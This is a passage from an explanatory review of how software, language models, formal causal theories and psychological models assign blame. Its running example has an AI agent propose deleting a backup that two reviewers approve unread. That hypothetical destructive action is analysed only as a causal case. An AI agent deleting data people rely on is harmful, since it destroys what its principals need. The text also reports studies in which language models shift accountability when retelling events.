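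Software can also extract accusations that people in a text make against each other. For *Who Blames Whom in a Crisis?*, Liang, Nicol and Zhang (2019) built a dataset of 998 newspaper articles about the US financial crisis. An annotator recorded a "blame tie" when one party blamed another and the text causally linked the second party to the harm. In one article, a man named Brason says that people "took the risks and should pay the price", which gives a tie from Brason to people. Given the list of parties, the software had to decide for every ordered pair whether the first blamed the second. Its best F1 score was about 70%, compared with 94% for two human annotators.

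That version combined the article's language with learned patterns of who usually blames whom. This improved the overall score but caused some errors. In an article about a speech by Barack Obama, it gave an 88% probability that Washington blamed Wall Street, although the article contained no such accusation. A version that used only the language got this right. An incident tool that relied on similar patterns could report that a company had blamed its contractor because companies often do.

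A writer can report an accusation without endorsing it. "The manager said the engineer should have protected the backup" is evidence that the manager blames the engineer, but it doesn't establish that protecting the backup was the engineer's job. Software should store the speaker with the claim, and treat the claim as a fact only if other evidence supports it.

It is also easy to mistake bad news for an accusation. *Threat Amplified, Blame Restrained* (Ahmed, 2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5 to classify 403 headlines about a measles outbreak in Bangladesh. The instructions counted a headline as blame only if it asserted that someone or something was at fault, so merely mentioning a vaccine shortage or an investigation did not count. The model's labels agreed closely with the final human labels (kappa 0.89), but it missed about 17% of the headlines that assigned blame. The two human coders had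 agreed less with each other (kappa 0.48) before a third person settled their disagreements, and one of the main sources of dispute was whether a headline assigned blame or only mentioned a problem.

### When language models retell an event

Language models can also change the wording before anyone makes a judgment. In *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?*, Park, Yang and Vaniushkina (2026) had three small commercial models rewrite 2,000 English news articles. Each article became a summary and a story of roughly 200 words told by an assigned narrator, such as a victim, a perpetrator or a neutral observer. The models declined some requests, leaving 1,923 pairs, each with a summary and a story by the same model.

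The two models that had not written a text then judged it against the original article. They checked for three changes that affect accountability: omitting the person who did the harm, swapping the perpetrator and victim, and turning a stated cause into only a sequence of events. They also decided whether the narrator's viewpoint justified each change. Omitted perpetrators and lost causes were six to seven times as common in stories as in summaries, and swapped roles did not occur in summaries. Both judges found an unjustified change in 6.4% of stories and 0.4% of summaries.

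Of the unjustified changes that concerned the perpetrator and had a clear direction, 67.4% made the perpetrator look less responsible. The figure is still 66.5% without the stories narrated by perpetrators, so those stories don't explain the tilt. Neutral observers were among the most lenient narrators, and only bereaved relatives made the perpetrator look worse more often than better. Part of the tilt may come from the kinds of change the researchers looked for, since leaving out the person who did the harm can hardly make that person look more responsible.

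Wording can obscure who is responsible even in active sentences, which a grammar check would miss. Passive verbs with no stated doer made up 11.6% of verbs in the original articles but only 5.9% in the stories, so by that measure the stories were clearer about who did what. In one article, a man allegedly raped his former partner after persuading her to come to his home. The story told by a neutral observer says that the conversation "escalated into an alleged sexual assault", which is active but makes the conversation the subject instead of the man.

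Fact-checking also missed many of these changes, because a story can leave out who did something or what caused it without contradicting its source. Of 562 stories that contradicted nothing in their articles, at least one judge found an accountability change in 34%. Both judges agreed on such a change in only 27 stories, or about 5%, so estimates of the problem's size depend heavily on how strict the judge is. Three of the researchers also disagreed with one another when they reviewed 18 cases in which the judges had split over whether a change was justified. One accepted 15 of the changes and another accepted two.

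The summaries, which are closer to what an incident tool would produce, mostly preserved who did what and what caused what. But they often turned claims into facts by dropping phrases such as "police said". If the software that assigns blame works from a summary, it could therefore receive the manager's accusation against the engineer as an established fact.

### Testing a model with paraphrases

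A language model's verdict can also depend on wording. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, gave 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole to four models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They made small edits to the posts, such as changing an irrelevant detail, or retold them from a different point of view. The small edits changed 7.5% of verdicts, about as many as the models' inconsistency would change anyway, since 4% to 13% of verdicts, depending on the model, varied when the text stayed the same. Retelling the post changed 24.3%. Across all the edits, 50.6% of verdicts that blamed everyone changed, compared with 8.9% of those that blamed only the other party.

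The researchers also adapted the question to fit each form of narration, so the 24.3% may partly reflect the new question. That effect could be large, since 22.8% of verdicts changed when they left the posts unchanged and only asked for the explanation before the verdict. The word used for the judgment can also matter. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), a study of patients with harmful habits such as smoking, found that models were much less willing than people to assign "fault" in identical scenarios, while people were not comparably sensitive to that framing.

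None of these experiments isolates the effect of agentive wording. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Contextual StereoSet*, came closer with a small test that compared "someone broke into a car" with "a car was broken into". The change in wording shifted GPT-3.5's predictions about whether a witness would go to the police by 13.2 percentage points. But GPT-3.5 is an old model, and the question was not about blame.

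A paraphrase test would measure the effect directly. The tester writes two descriptions of an event that state the same facts but differ in agentive wording. For the lost backup, one could be "Two reviewers approved the deletion without reading the proposal", and the other "The deletion went through on approvals from two reviewers who had not read the proposal". Shortening the second to "The deletion went through" would make the comparison unfair, because a model can't be expected to blame reviewers the text doesn't mention.

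The tester then asks the same question about each version many times and compares the average ratings. A third version with an irrelevant edit, such as a different weekday, shows how much the ratings move when any text changes. Suppose the reviewers' blame averages 70 out of 100 with the agentive wording and 58 with the other, while repeated runs and the irrelevant edit move the average by only 2 points. The agentive wording then probably caused the 12-point gap. Repeating the test on many events would show whether the gap usually goes in the same direction, which a count of changed verdicts would not show. If the model divides blame into shares that add up to 100%, the tester should also check who receives the blame that the reviewers lose.

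The hardest part is making sure that the two versions state the same facts. A language model can write the pairs easily, but Park and colleagues' results suggest that people should check whether either version leaves out who acted or what caused the event. Pairs can also come from real news reports. *Responsibility Perspective Transfer for Italian Femicide News* (2023) matched 2,571 pairs of sentences about the same cases, in which one sentence blames the perpetrator more strongly than the other does. These pairs show how journalists write, but the two sentences may also report different details.

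A model that passes this test could score worse against human reference answers than one that fails it, because the people who gave those answers may have reacted to the wording too. But when a tool judges an incident, sensitivity to wording gives whoever writes the report an advantage. The tool could reduce that advantage by judging several checked paraphrases of the report and showing the range of its verdicts.

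## Formal tests of causation and degrees of responsibility

Since 2001 computer scientists have used models made of variables and equations to define when one event actually caused another. They have also used these definitions to build measures of responsibility and blame that give each party a number between 0 and 1. Once someone has turned a report into such a model, the report's wording can no longer change the verdict, though the choice of variables and equations still can.

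### A model of the lost backup

A structural causal model consists of variables, the values each variable can take, and equations that show how the variables depend on one another. Factors outside the model fix the exogenous variables, and the equations determine the rest, which are endogenous. A context is one setting of the exogenous variables and describes the circumstances of a specific case.

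The lost backup needs six endogenous variables: the manager's instruction, the engineer's failure to protect the backup, the AI agent's proposal, the approvals of the two reviewers (Priya and Tom) and the loss. As before, each is 1 or 0. The context makes the instruction, the engineer's lapse and both approvals equal to 1. A new equation gives the proposal, and the earlier one gives the loss:

proposal = instruction

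loss = min(proposal, backup unprotected, max(Priya's approval, Tom's approval))

The equals sign works like an assignment in a computer program, so the instruction determines the proposal and not the reverse. To work out what would have happened otherwise, an analyst makes an intervention, replacing one variable's equation with a fixed value and recalculating everything that depends on it. Setting the instruction to 0 makes both the proposal and the loss 0. Setting the proposal to 0 also prevents the loss, but leaves the instruction at 1.

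The but-for test requires one intervention for each party. The loss would not have occurred without the manager's instruction, the engineer's lapse or the AI agent's proposal, so each is a but-for cause. Neither reviewer's approval is a but-for cause, because the other approval keeps the maximum at 1. However, the backup would have survived if both reviewers had refused.

### The Halpern-Pearl definition

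In 2001, Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl published a definition that deals with this problem. Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, describe it as perhaps the most prominent definition of actual causation now in use. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) calls it the most influential account, but notes that researchers are still finding counterexamples and proposing new definitions.

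The definition applies the but-for test under altered circumstances, with limits on which alterations count. In the original version, an event X is an actual cause of an outcome, in a given model and context, if it meets three conditions:

- **AC1.** X and the outcome both happened.
- **AC2.** There is a set W of other variables, and a setting of them, for which two things are true. (a) With W at that setting, changing X prevents the outcome. (b) With W at that setting and X as it actually was, the outcome still happens, even if the analyst returns any of the variables outside W to their actual values.
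- **AC3.** X contains nothing superfluous, so no smaller part of it meets the first two conditions.

AC3 matters when X combines several events. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then the combination of dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

The two approvals overdetermine the loss, meaning that both occurred and either alone would have been enough for it. To check Priya's approval, the analyst puts Tom's approval in W and sets it to 0. The loss then happens if Priya approves and doesn't happen if she refuses, so her approval meets AC2 and is a cause. Tom's approval is a cause by the same reasoning.

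In preemption, one event brings about the outcome and cuts off another that would otherwise have done so. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock shatters it just before Billy's arrives. The lost backup would be a case of preemption if the system deleted files at the first approval and Priya's came a second before Tom's. The model then needs variables for whose approval triggered the deletion:

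Priya's trigger = Priya's approval

Tom's trigger = min(Tom's approval, 1 − Priya's trigger)

loss = min(proposal, backup unprotected, max(Priya's trigger, Tom's trigger))

Priya's approval still fails the but-for test, because Tom's would have triggered the deletion a second later. But it meets AC2 once the analyst sets Tom's approval to 0. For Tom, the analyst sets Priya's approval to 0, and the loss then depends on Tom's approval, as AC2(a) requires. However, AC2(b) also requires the loss to happen when the analyst resets Tom's trigger to its actual value of 0, and it doesn't, so only Priya's approval is a cause. Tom therefore helped to cause the loss if the system waited for both approvals, as the rest of this example assumes, but not if it acted on the first.

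The original definition wrongly counts some actions as causes. Suppose a prisoner dies if either A loads B's gun and B shoots, or C loads and shoots a gun. A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C kills the prisoner. The original definition counts A's loading of the gun as a cause of the death. Halpern and Pearl corrected this in 2005 by making AC2(b) stricter. The change doesn't affect the verdicts on the reviewers.

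Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, made a larger change by letting the analyst freeze the variables in W only at their actual values, which makes AC2(b) unnecessary. Freezing Tom's approval at 1 doesn't make Priya's decisive, so neither approval alone is a cause. The two together are the cause, and each is "part of a cause". Halpern says no version can be convincingly proved right, and judges them by their usefulness. This section uses the 2001 version unless otherwise noted, because the measure of responsibility below builds on it.

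### Degree of responsibility

To rank causes, Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, count how much else would have to change before an act became decisive. If an act is a cause, its degree of responsibility is

1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other variables the analyst must change before the outcome depends on that act. If the act is not a cause, its degree is 0.

In an 11–0 vote, five other people must switch before one voter's choice is decisive, so k is 5 and each voter's degree is 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, every winning vote is already decisive, so k is 0 and each winning voter's degree is 1. In the backup case, one other approval must change before Priya's becomes decisive, which gives Priya and Tom 1/2 each:

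| Party | Passes the but-for test? | 2001 definition | 2015 definition | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Yes | Cause | Cause | 1 |
| Engineer | Yes | Cause | Cause | 1 |
| AI agent | Yes | Cause | Cause | 1 |
| Priya | No | Cause | Part of a cause | 1/2 |
| Tom | No | Cause | Part of a cause | 1/2 |

These degrees add up to 4, so they are not shares of fault. Dividing each by 4 would give 25% to the manager and 12.5% to Priya, but the definition doesn't justify that step. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) instead requires completeness, meaning that responsibility must total 1. Each party gets a weight between 0 and 1, and an institution gets whatever responsibility the individual parties don't carry.

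Chockler and Halpern suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name than "degree of responsibility", and the backup case shows why. If the rules had required two approvals, both would have been decisive and each reviewer's degree would have risen from 1/2 to 1, though neither reviewer would have been more careless. If ten reviewers had approved where one was enough, each would have had a degree of 1/10. The measure also assigns the same degree, 1, to the only voter in a 1–0 election and to each voter on the winning side of a 100–99 election.

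They also propose weighting the variables, so that larger contributions count for more. In their illustration, one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch, another dumps 100, and the porch collapses because it can hold only 999. Without weights, they give each person a degree of responsibility of 1/2. But removing either load would have prevented the collapse, so by their definition both degrees should be 1, with or without weights. The weights would matter if the porch could hold only 50 pounds, because either load alone would then be enough to collapse it. The weighted degrees would be 0.9 and 0.1.

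### Degree of blame

Degree of responsibility is calculated from known facts, but the parties had to act without knowing all of them. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a party's degree of blame as its expected degree of responsibility, given what it believed before acting. The analyst works out the party's degree of responsibility in each situation it considered possible, then averages the results, weighting each by the probability the party gave that situation.

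Suppose Priya thought there was a 60% chance that the backup was protected, a 30% chance that it was unprotected and Tom would approve, and a 10% chance that it was unprotected and Tom would refuse. Her degrees of responsibility in these situations are 0, 1/2 and 1, so her degree of blame is

0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.25.

If she had read the proposal, she would have known that the backup was unprotected. With a 75% chance that Tom would approve, her degree of blame would be 0.75 × 1/2 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.625. The definition works with either set of beliefs, so whoever applies it has to choose which set to use. Chockler and Halpern note that different legal theories use the beliefs a party had before acting, those it should have had, or those it had afterwards.

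### Blameworthiness and the cost of acting otherwise

Degree of blame takes no account of what else a party could have done or how hard it would have been. A man who could have saved someone only by giving up his own life made a difference to the death, but few people would blame him. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, compare the party's act with each alternative. The blameworthiness of act a relative to alternative b is

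δ × (N − extra cost of b) / N.

Here δ is how much less likely the bad outcome would have been under b, or 0 if b would not have made it less likely. The extra cost is how much more b would have cost than a, or 0 if b was no more costly. Costs can include time, effort, distress or danger. N is a number larger than the cost of any available act, and a larger N makes cost count for less. The party's overall score is the highest score across the alternatives.

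Suppose Priya should have known that the backup was unprotected and that Tom had a 75% chance of approving. Reading the proposal and refusing would have lowered the chance of loss from 100% to 75%, so δ is 0.25. If the extra cost is 10 and N is 100, the score is 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225. If refusing and also warning Tom would have cut the chance of loss to 10% at an extra cost of 20, the score for that option is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Priya's blameworthiness is 0.72, the score for the better option she passed up.

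Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intention separately. Roughly, a party intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its act not affected that outcome. In one of their examples, Louis plants a bomb at a restaurant table to kill a cousin who is ahead of him in line for an inheritance. He would have planted it even if it could not affect the cousin's lunch companion, so he intends the cousin's death but not the companion's. The reviewers would presumably have approved the request even if approving it had posed no danger to the backup, so they did not intend the loss.

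Awkwardly, the formula assigns no blame to someone who intentionally causes a harm that was certain to happen anyway. Suppose that Jones poisons Smith, and that Black would otherwise have persuaded Jones to shoot Smith. If Jones was certain to kill Smith one way or the other, his blameworthiness is 0. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this result, arguing that real cases are never so certain. But two reviewers can easily each be almost certain that the other would cause the harm anyway, and if neither can influence the other, both score close to 0.

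### Blame for groups

Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, address this problem with an example. A hundred fishermen live beside a lake, and all the fish will die if ten or more of them overfish. Each fisherman correctly expects at least ten others to overfish, and overfishes too. Each has a blameworthiness near 0, yet the group is clearly to blame.

They solve this by first scoring the group on how much it could have lowered the chance of the outcome by coordinating. They then reduce the score according to how difficult coordinating would have been. The fishermen's group score is high if they could easily have agreed on fines for overfishing, and close to 0 if no two of them share a language.

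They then divide the group's score using the Shapley value, a method from cooperative game theory. Each member's share is the average amount that member adds to the score on joining the group, taken over every order in which the members could join. The shares add up to the group's score and do not depend on the members' names. If the scores change, a member's share never falls as long as that member adds at least as much to every possible group as before. The Shapley value is the only rule with all three properties.

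Suppose neither reviewer could have prevented the loss alone, but together they could have done so at a cost that makes their joint score 0.9. Whichever reviewer joins second adds the full 0.9, so averaging over the two orders gives each 0.45. If the group also includes the engineer, who could have prevented the loss alone at the same cost, its score is still 0.9, but the engineer's share is 0.6 and each reviewer's falls to 0.15. Unlike degrees of responsibility, these numbers can serve as shares of a total.

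Individual shares add up to the group's blameworthiness only if everyone is judged by the same beliefs and costs. In Friedenberg and Halpern's main example, a bill needs four yes votes from a committee of seven, and five members vote no. One of the five thought each colleague had a 60% chance of voting yes and that members could raise those chances by lobbying together. By her beliefs, the group's blameworthiness is about 0.390 and her share is 0.073. Another thought the chance was only 40%, which makes the group's blameworthiness 0.560 and her share 0.125. Adding these two shares would mix different totals. A member with the first set of beliefs who voted yes would still have a share of 0.022, because she too could have lobbied.

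Some philosophers and logicians reject parts of this approach. Friedenberg and Halpern cite David Cooper's argument that collective responsibility can't always be divided, just as no ingredient accounts for a fixed part of a stew's flavour. Naumov (2018), in *Knowledge and Blameworthiness*, argues that a group is to blame only if it knew how to prevent the outcome. This would excuse a group if none of its members knew of the only way to prevent it.

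Friedenberg and Halpern also allow each party only one act, while AI agents usually take many steps. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds degrees of responsibility to a logic for reasoning about strategies, and shows that checking statements in the extended logic is in the same broad class of difficulty as checking them in an earlier logic of this kind.

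### Three objections

The most common objection is that the verdict depends on the choice of variables. Suppose an analyst cares only about whether Priya's approval led to the loss and adds a variable for "Tom approved and Priya did not". The loss now requires either that Priya approved or that the new variable is true. These are the equations of the preemption model under different names, so Priya's approval is a cause and Tom's isn't, even if the system waited for both. Halpern discusses the same change in a model of a forest fire and considers it an advantage, because the extra variable shows what the analyst cares about. In an audit, this change could clear Tom without any new evidence.

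Whether something counts as a cause can also depend on which values a variable can take. In another of Halpern's examples, company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant in a river, company B dumps 60, and 80 kilograms is enough to kill the fish. Under the 2001 definition, B is a cause if A could have dumped 50 kilograms, because B's pollution would have been decisive in that case, but not if A could only have dumped 100 kilograms or nothing. Under the 2015 definition, B is not a cause either way.

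Halpern and Pearl accept in *Causes and Explanations* that the choice of model is ultimately subjective and depends partly on its purpose. Halpern warns in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014) that people can abuse the choice of variables, and that a story does not always determine which ones to use. He usually replies that models at least help people argue about the right question, but this doesn't explain why they need equations to do so.

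Fischer gives a better answer in *Broken Brakes and Dreaming Drivers*. In a case inspired by a 1928 Alabama lawsuit, a rental company fails to repair a car's brakes, and the driver hits a pedestrian without trying to brake. Neither failure passes the but-for test, and legal scholars disagree about which was the cause. One of them, Richard Wright, first prioritized the driver's failure and later the company's. In a simple model the two failures are interchangeable, so any definition that makes one a cause must do the same for the other. The model therefore doesn't settle the dispute, and anyone who wants to single out the driver has to point to a fact that breaks the symmetry. For the reviewers, that fact could be when the deletion ran.

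A second objection is that two cases can have the same equations but call for different verdicts. In one example, an assassin decides not to poison a victim's coffee, and a bodyguard adds an antidote anyway. The victim survives if there is an antidote or no poison, just as the deletion goes through if Priya or Tom approves. The 2001 definition therefore counts the bodyguard's act as a cause of survival for the same formal reason that it counts Priya's approval as a cause of the loss, though most people would deny that the bodyguard's act caused the survival. The 2015 definition also treats the cases alike, making each act part of a cause. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, concludes that causation must involve more than the equations.

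The usual remedy is to add norms. In *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013), Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock rank possible situations by how normal they are. An altered situation can show that something was a cause only if it is at least as normal as what actually happened. The bodyguard's antidote would be decisive only if the cup were poisoned, which is less normal than an unpoisoned cup, so the antidote no longer counts as a cause. Making Priya's approval decisive requires a situation in which both reviewers refuse. If their job is to read proposals and reject dangerous ones, that situation is more normal than the real one, and her approval remains a cause.

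A third objection is that someone must decide what is normal. If everyone at the company approves requests without reading them, a ranking based on habit would make two refusals abnormal and clear both reviewers, while a ranking based on the written rules would not. Halpern and Hitchcock expect such disagreements, and use them to explain why people who agree on the facts can disagree about causes. Leaving norms out isn't neutral either, because anyone in the company who could have protected the backup and didn't would pass the but-for test, and only a norm about whose job it was separates the engineer from the rest. Their *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) says that analysts must justify their models, and that the principles for doing so need much more work.

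### What the text must supply

Software can do the calculations once it has a model. Deciding whether a single event is a cause under the 2015 definition is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast for every large model. But the backup model has only six yes-or-no variables and 64 possible settings, so a computer can check them all instantly. The difficult part is finding the inputs:

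| Input | What depends on it | In the lost backup |
|---|---|---|
| Events and parties, including omissions | Every measure | Whether the report mentions the engineer's lapse |
| Rules linking the events | Every measure | That one approval was enough |
| Timing and priority | Preemption or overdetermination | Whether the deletion ran before Tom approved |
| Norms and duties | Which causes count | Whether reviewers had to read proposals |
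| Beliefs, actual or expected | Degree of blame and blameworthiness | What each reviewer thought the other would do |
| Alternatives and their costs | Blameworthiness | How long reading would have taken |
| Ways to coordinate | Group blameworthiness | Whether the reviewers could have split the work |

Ibrahim, Klesel and colleagues, in *Actual Causality Canvas*, built a tool that automates the reasoning and helps with parts of the modelling. Users can build a model by hand or convert one from an existing source, such as a diagram of possible attacks on a computer system. They then set the context from logs, recordings or witness reports, and ask whether a particular event caused the outcome. Ibrahim and colleagues stress that the model should state explicitly which causes preempt others, whether because of timing, a contract or a design rule, such as a drone pilot's command overriding the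 autopilot.

Errors in the inputs carry through to the results. If the extraction software misses Tom, Priya's degree of responsibility doubles from 1/2 to 1. Incident reports also rarely state probabilities or costs, so an analyst or a language model has to estimate them. Degrees of responsibility don't need these estimates, so they are easier to defend from a written account than blame scores are. The analyst can at least show how much a blame score depends on the assumptions behind it. Priya's degree of blame was 0.25 by her own beliefs and 0.625 by the beliefs she would have had if she had read the proposal.

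## Models of how people assign blame

Chockler and Halpern derive their degrees of responsibility and blame from a definition of causation, but people's judgments of the same cases often differ from these degrees. Psychologists have tried to explain how people make these judgments. Programmers have implemented some of the resulting theories in software, and the theories also help explain what human reference answers measure.

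### Three theories as procedures

Most psychological theories of blame describe a series of judgments that an observer makes about the person involved. *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame* (Alicke, 2000) summarises two of the best known. In one of them, Bernard Weiner's, the observer first decides whether a person or something impersonal caused the harm, then considers how much control the person had over the outcome and whether there were mitigating circumstances.

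Kelly Shaver's theory has three stages: causation, responsibility and blame. Someone who caused a harm is more responsible for it if they foresaw it, intended it and acted without coercion. They deserve blame only if they have no acceptable excuse or justification. Shaver argued that judgments that depart from this pattern are more likely to contain errors, though he did not claim that everyone reasons this way. Software that followed his stages could therefore be right even when it disagreed with human reference answers.

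Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, proposed the Path Model, in which the questions depend on whether the act was intentional:

1. Did something happen that violated a norm?
2. Did a person or group cause it?
3. Did they bring it about intentionally?
4. If so, did their reasons justify it?
5. If not, should they have prevented it, and could they have done so?

Duty comes before capacity in the last step because judging duty usually takes less information. An observer who hears that a car killed a pedestrian already knows that drivers have a duty to avoid this, but must find out what this driver could see and do. The Path Model has no separate step for responsibility, a concept Malle et al. call "hopelessly equivocal". Researchers have used the word for causation, duty, intention and blame.

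To test the order of the steps, the same researchers told people about a harmful event and let them ask questions. People mostly asked first about the cause, then about intention, and then, if the act was intentional, about reasons. If it was unintentional, they often asked whether someone could have prevented it, but also about background details and other people's involvement. The order was similar when people had only two seconds to accept or refuse each piece of information.

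Another experiment tested the split at intention. Participants read a sentence such as "Eric broke Monica's arm", which most people take to describe an accident, and rated Eric's blame. They then took longer to revise the rating if they learned his reasons, which implied that he had acted on purpose, than if they learned whether he could have prevented the injury. These results support the Path Model as an account of how people gather information. There is less evidence on duty, because most studies use stories in which the person clearly had a duty to prevent the harm.

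People do not always work through every step, because they can infer several answers from a few words. "He forgot his wife's birthday" implies both that the lapse was unintentional and that he had a duty to remember. Software that processes incident reports needs to make similar inferences.

### The two reviewers

In the lost backup case, the loss violated a norm, and Priya and Tom both contributed to it by approving the deletion without reading it. Neither approval passes the but-for test, but in the Path Model even a modest causal contribution is enough for intention to matter. Neither reviewer intended the loss, so their blame depends on whether they had the duty and the capacity to prevent it.

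If their job was to read proposals, both had a duty to prevent the loss. Capacity is harder to judge, because Priya could not have saved the backup just by refusing but might have saved it by also warning Tom. Her blame therefore depends on which alternatives the observer thinks of, and a report can influence that. In one study that Malle and colleagues cite, people blamed a driver more for a freak accident when the researchers drew attention to the option of wearing seat belts.

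The result also depends on which event the observer is judging. Priya lost the backup unintentionally, but she intentionally approved a proposal she hadn't read. Under the Path Model, blame for the approval depends on her reasons. A queue of urgent requests might partly justify approving the proposal unread, but wanting to leave early would not. Software based on the Path Model should record whether it is judging the loss or the approval, because the two judgments need different evidence.

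### Blame in a chain of command

Mao and Gratch (2012), in *Modeling Social Causality and Responsibility Judgment in Multi-Agent Interactions*, wrote a program that uses Shaver's factors but relaxes their strict order. It needs a description of the available plans, including each action's preconditions and effects, who performs it and who has authority over it. It also needs a record of what people did and said, with each statement coded as an order, a request, a refusal or another kind of speech act. The program then applies rules to infer what each person intended, knew and was free to do. Some of the main ones are:

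| Evidence | Inference |
|---|---|
| A superior gives an order | The superior intends the act, and the subordinate has an obligation to do it |
| One person tells another that an act will cause harm | Both know about the harm |
| A subordinate proposes a different act | The subordinate does not intend the original act, and both know of an alternative |
| A subordinate accepts an order without having shown any willingness | The superior coerced the subordinate |
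| Someone follows a plan to reach a goal | They intend the goal and the steps it requires, but not the side effects |
| A subordinate can carry out an order in several ways | The order coerces only the effects that all those ways share |

To find the responsible party, the program starts with whoever performed the harmful action. If a superior coerced that person into causing the outcome, responsibility moves to the superior, and the program repeats the check one level higher. Once it finds no coercion, the party it has reached is primarily responsible, and others who helped make the outcome possible are secondarily responsible. The primary party's degree of responsibility is high if they intended the outcome, low if they did not, and medium if the evidence is unclear. The amount of blame is this degree multiplied by the severity of the outcome.

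In a military training exercise, a lieutenant orders a sergeant to send two squads to help another unit. The sergeant objects that this would split their forces, and suggests sending one. The lieutenant repeats the order, and the sergeant passes it to a squad leader, who carries it out. The program moves responsibility for the split from the squad leader to the sergeant and then to the lieutenant. It also infers that the lieutenant intended the split, because he knew of an alternative that would have avoided it. But he may have thought that one squad was too few and accepted the split as a drawback. Unless the plan lists stronger support as an effect of sending two squads, the program can treat a side effect that someone merely accepted as one they intended.

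The lost backup shows other limits. Suppose the AI agent carries out the deletion after approval, but could have freed enough space by deleting other files. Because it had this alternative, the rules do not treat the manager's order as coercing the loss, and the AI agent is primarily responsible. Its degree of responsibility is low because the loss was a side effect of freeing space. The reviewers are secondarily responsible because they made the deletion possible, but their failure to read the proposal makes no difference. The engineer is probably assigned no responsibility, since leaving a file unprotected is not an action in the record. The program does not model excuses either, although another researcher had already extended it to cover negligence.

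In the training exercise, other software converted the conversation into speech acts. An incident report would need a similar conversion, along with a description of the plans. In 2011, Mao, Ge and Li came closer to handling such text with a model that started from written causal scenarios. Yu and colleagues list this model among the earlier computational work based on attribution theory.

### How well the program matches people

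Mao and Gratch tested the program's inferences against the judgments of 48 students and staff at the University of Southern California. The participants read versions of a story in which a company's new programme harms the environment, and answered questions about what the chairman and vice president wanted, knew and intended, and whether anyone had coerced them. The program's answers agreed well with theirs (average kappa 0.732). People disagreed most about whether the chairman intended a harm that he knew about but did not care about. The program's answer was no, but 10 of 30 people said yes.

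Participants also rated how much blame each executive deserved, from 1 (little) to 6 (lots):

| Version of the story | Party the program blames | Chairman's average blame | Vice president's average blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither foresees the harm | Vice president | 3.00 | 3.73 |
| The chairman orders the programme after a warning | Chairman | 5.63 | 3.77 |
| The vice president also prefers a harmless alternative | Chairman | 5.63 | 3.23 |
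| The vice president can choose, and picks the harmful option | Vice president | 4.13 | 5.20 |

The program always picked the executive whom participants blamed more. But participants also gave the other executive considerable blame, averaging between 3.00 and 4.13. The program is therefore better at finding the main culprit than at dividing blame.

In a second study, 27 people judged four versions of the firing squad story, in which only some rifles hold live bullets. The program matched the most common answer in three versions, while Chockler and Halpern's measure matched it in one. In the fourth version, the commander ordered the marksmen to shoot but let each choose live bullets or blanks. The program assigned blame only to the marksmen who chose live bullets. People were split between that answer and also blaming the commander. The comparison favours the program somewhat, because the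 researchers wrote the new versions to vary intention and coercion, which Chockler and Halpern's measure leaves out.

### Predicting how much responsibility people assign

The program has only three degrees of responsibility. To predict finer differences, Langenhoff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting responsibility judgments from dispositional inferences and causal attributions*, studied votes in small political committees. Their model adds two influences:

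responsibility = a + b × surprise + c × importance

The researchers estimated a, b and c from participants' answers. Surprise is the gap between how a member voted and how an observer would have expected them to vote, given their party and the other votes. A surprising vote suggests that the member had a strong personal preference. Importance depends on how close the vote was to being decisive, which the researchers measured with Chockler and Halpern's 1/(k + 1). Importance also falls as more people contribute to the outcome.

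In the first experiment, 40 people rated the surprise and importance of votes in 27 cases. The model's values correlated with the average ratings at 0.98 for surprise and 0.92 for importance. The ratings also suggested that the number of contributors might matter. When a policy needed only one yes vote and received exactly one, that vote was as decisive as each of five yes votes for a policy that needed all five, but participants rated the single vote about 22 points more important on a 100-point scale. Part of this gap may have come from surprise, since the single voter had gone against his party.

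In the second experiment, 208 people rated responsibility in 170 cases. The full model's predictions had a correlation of 0.77 with the average ratings. The correlation was 0.76 without surprise and 0.29 with surprise alone. Including surprise improved the model in a stricter statistical comparison, but importance clearly accounted for most of the model's fit.

The third experiment compared a vote to change the font of government documents with a vote to bring back corporal punishment in schools. How decisive a vote was strongly affected how much responsibility people assigned for the font change, but had a much smaller and uncertain effect for corporal punishment. Decisiveness had no detectable effect on how morally wrong people thought the vote was.

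In the fourth experiment, 50 people judged votes on 24 policies, and importance mattered about as much for bad policies as for neutral ones. Langenhoff and her co-authors suggest that the wording of the question may explain why this result differs from the third experiment's. Participants in the third experiment judged responsibility for corporal punishment "being introduced in schools", which they may have taken to mean moral responsibility. Those in the fourth judged responsibility for "the policy passing", which they may have taken to mean causation. An automated tool's verdict could shift in the same way if one prompt names the harm and another names the decision that led to it.

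Measuring responsibility by surprise has the same problem as judging what is normal by habit. If people at the company routinely approve things without reading them, it is unsurprising that Priya did too, so the model would assign her less responsibility. Langenhoff and colleagues acknowledge that comparing an action with what a reasonable person would do gives a different answer.

### Norms, omissions and order

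People also tend to judge harmful actions more harshly than omissions with similar consequences. Similarly, Langenhoff and her co-authors found in their second experiment that participants held members more responsible for passing a policy by voting yes than for blocking one by voting no. Adding this difference to the model raised its correlation from 0.77 to 0.81. A no vote is still an action, though, and participants may have assumed that a yes vote showed stronger conviction. In the backup case, a bias against actions would favour the engineer, who failed to protect the file, over the AI agent that proposed deleting it.

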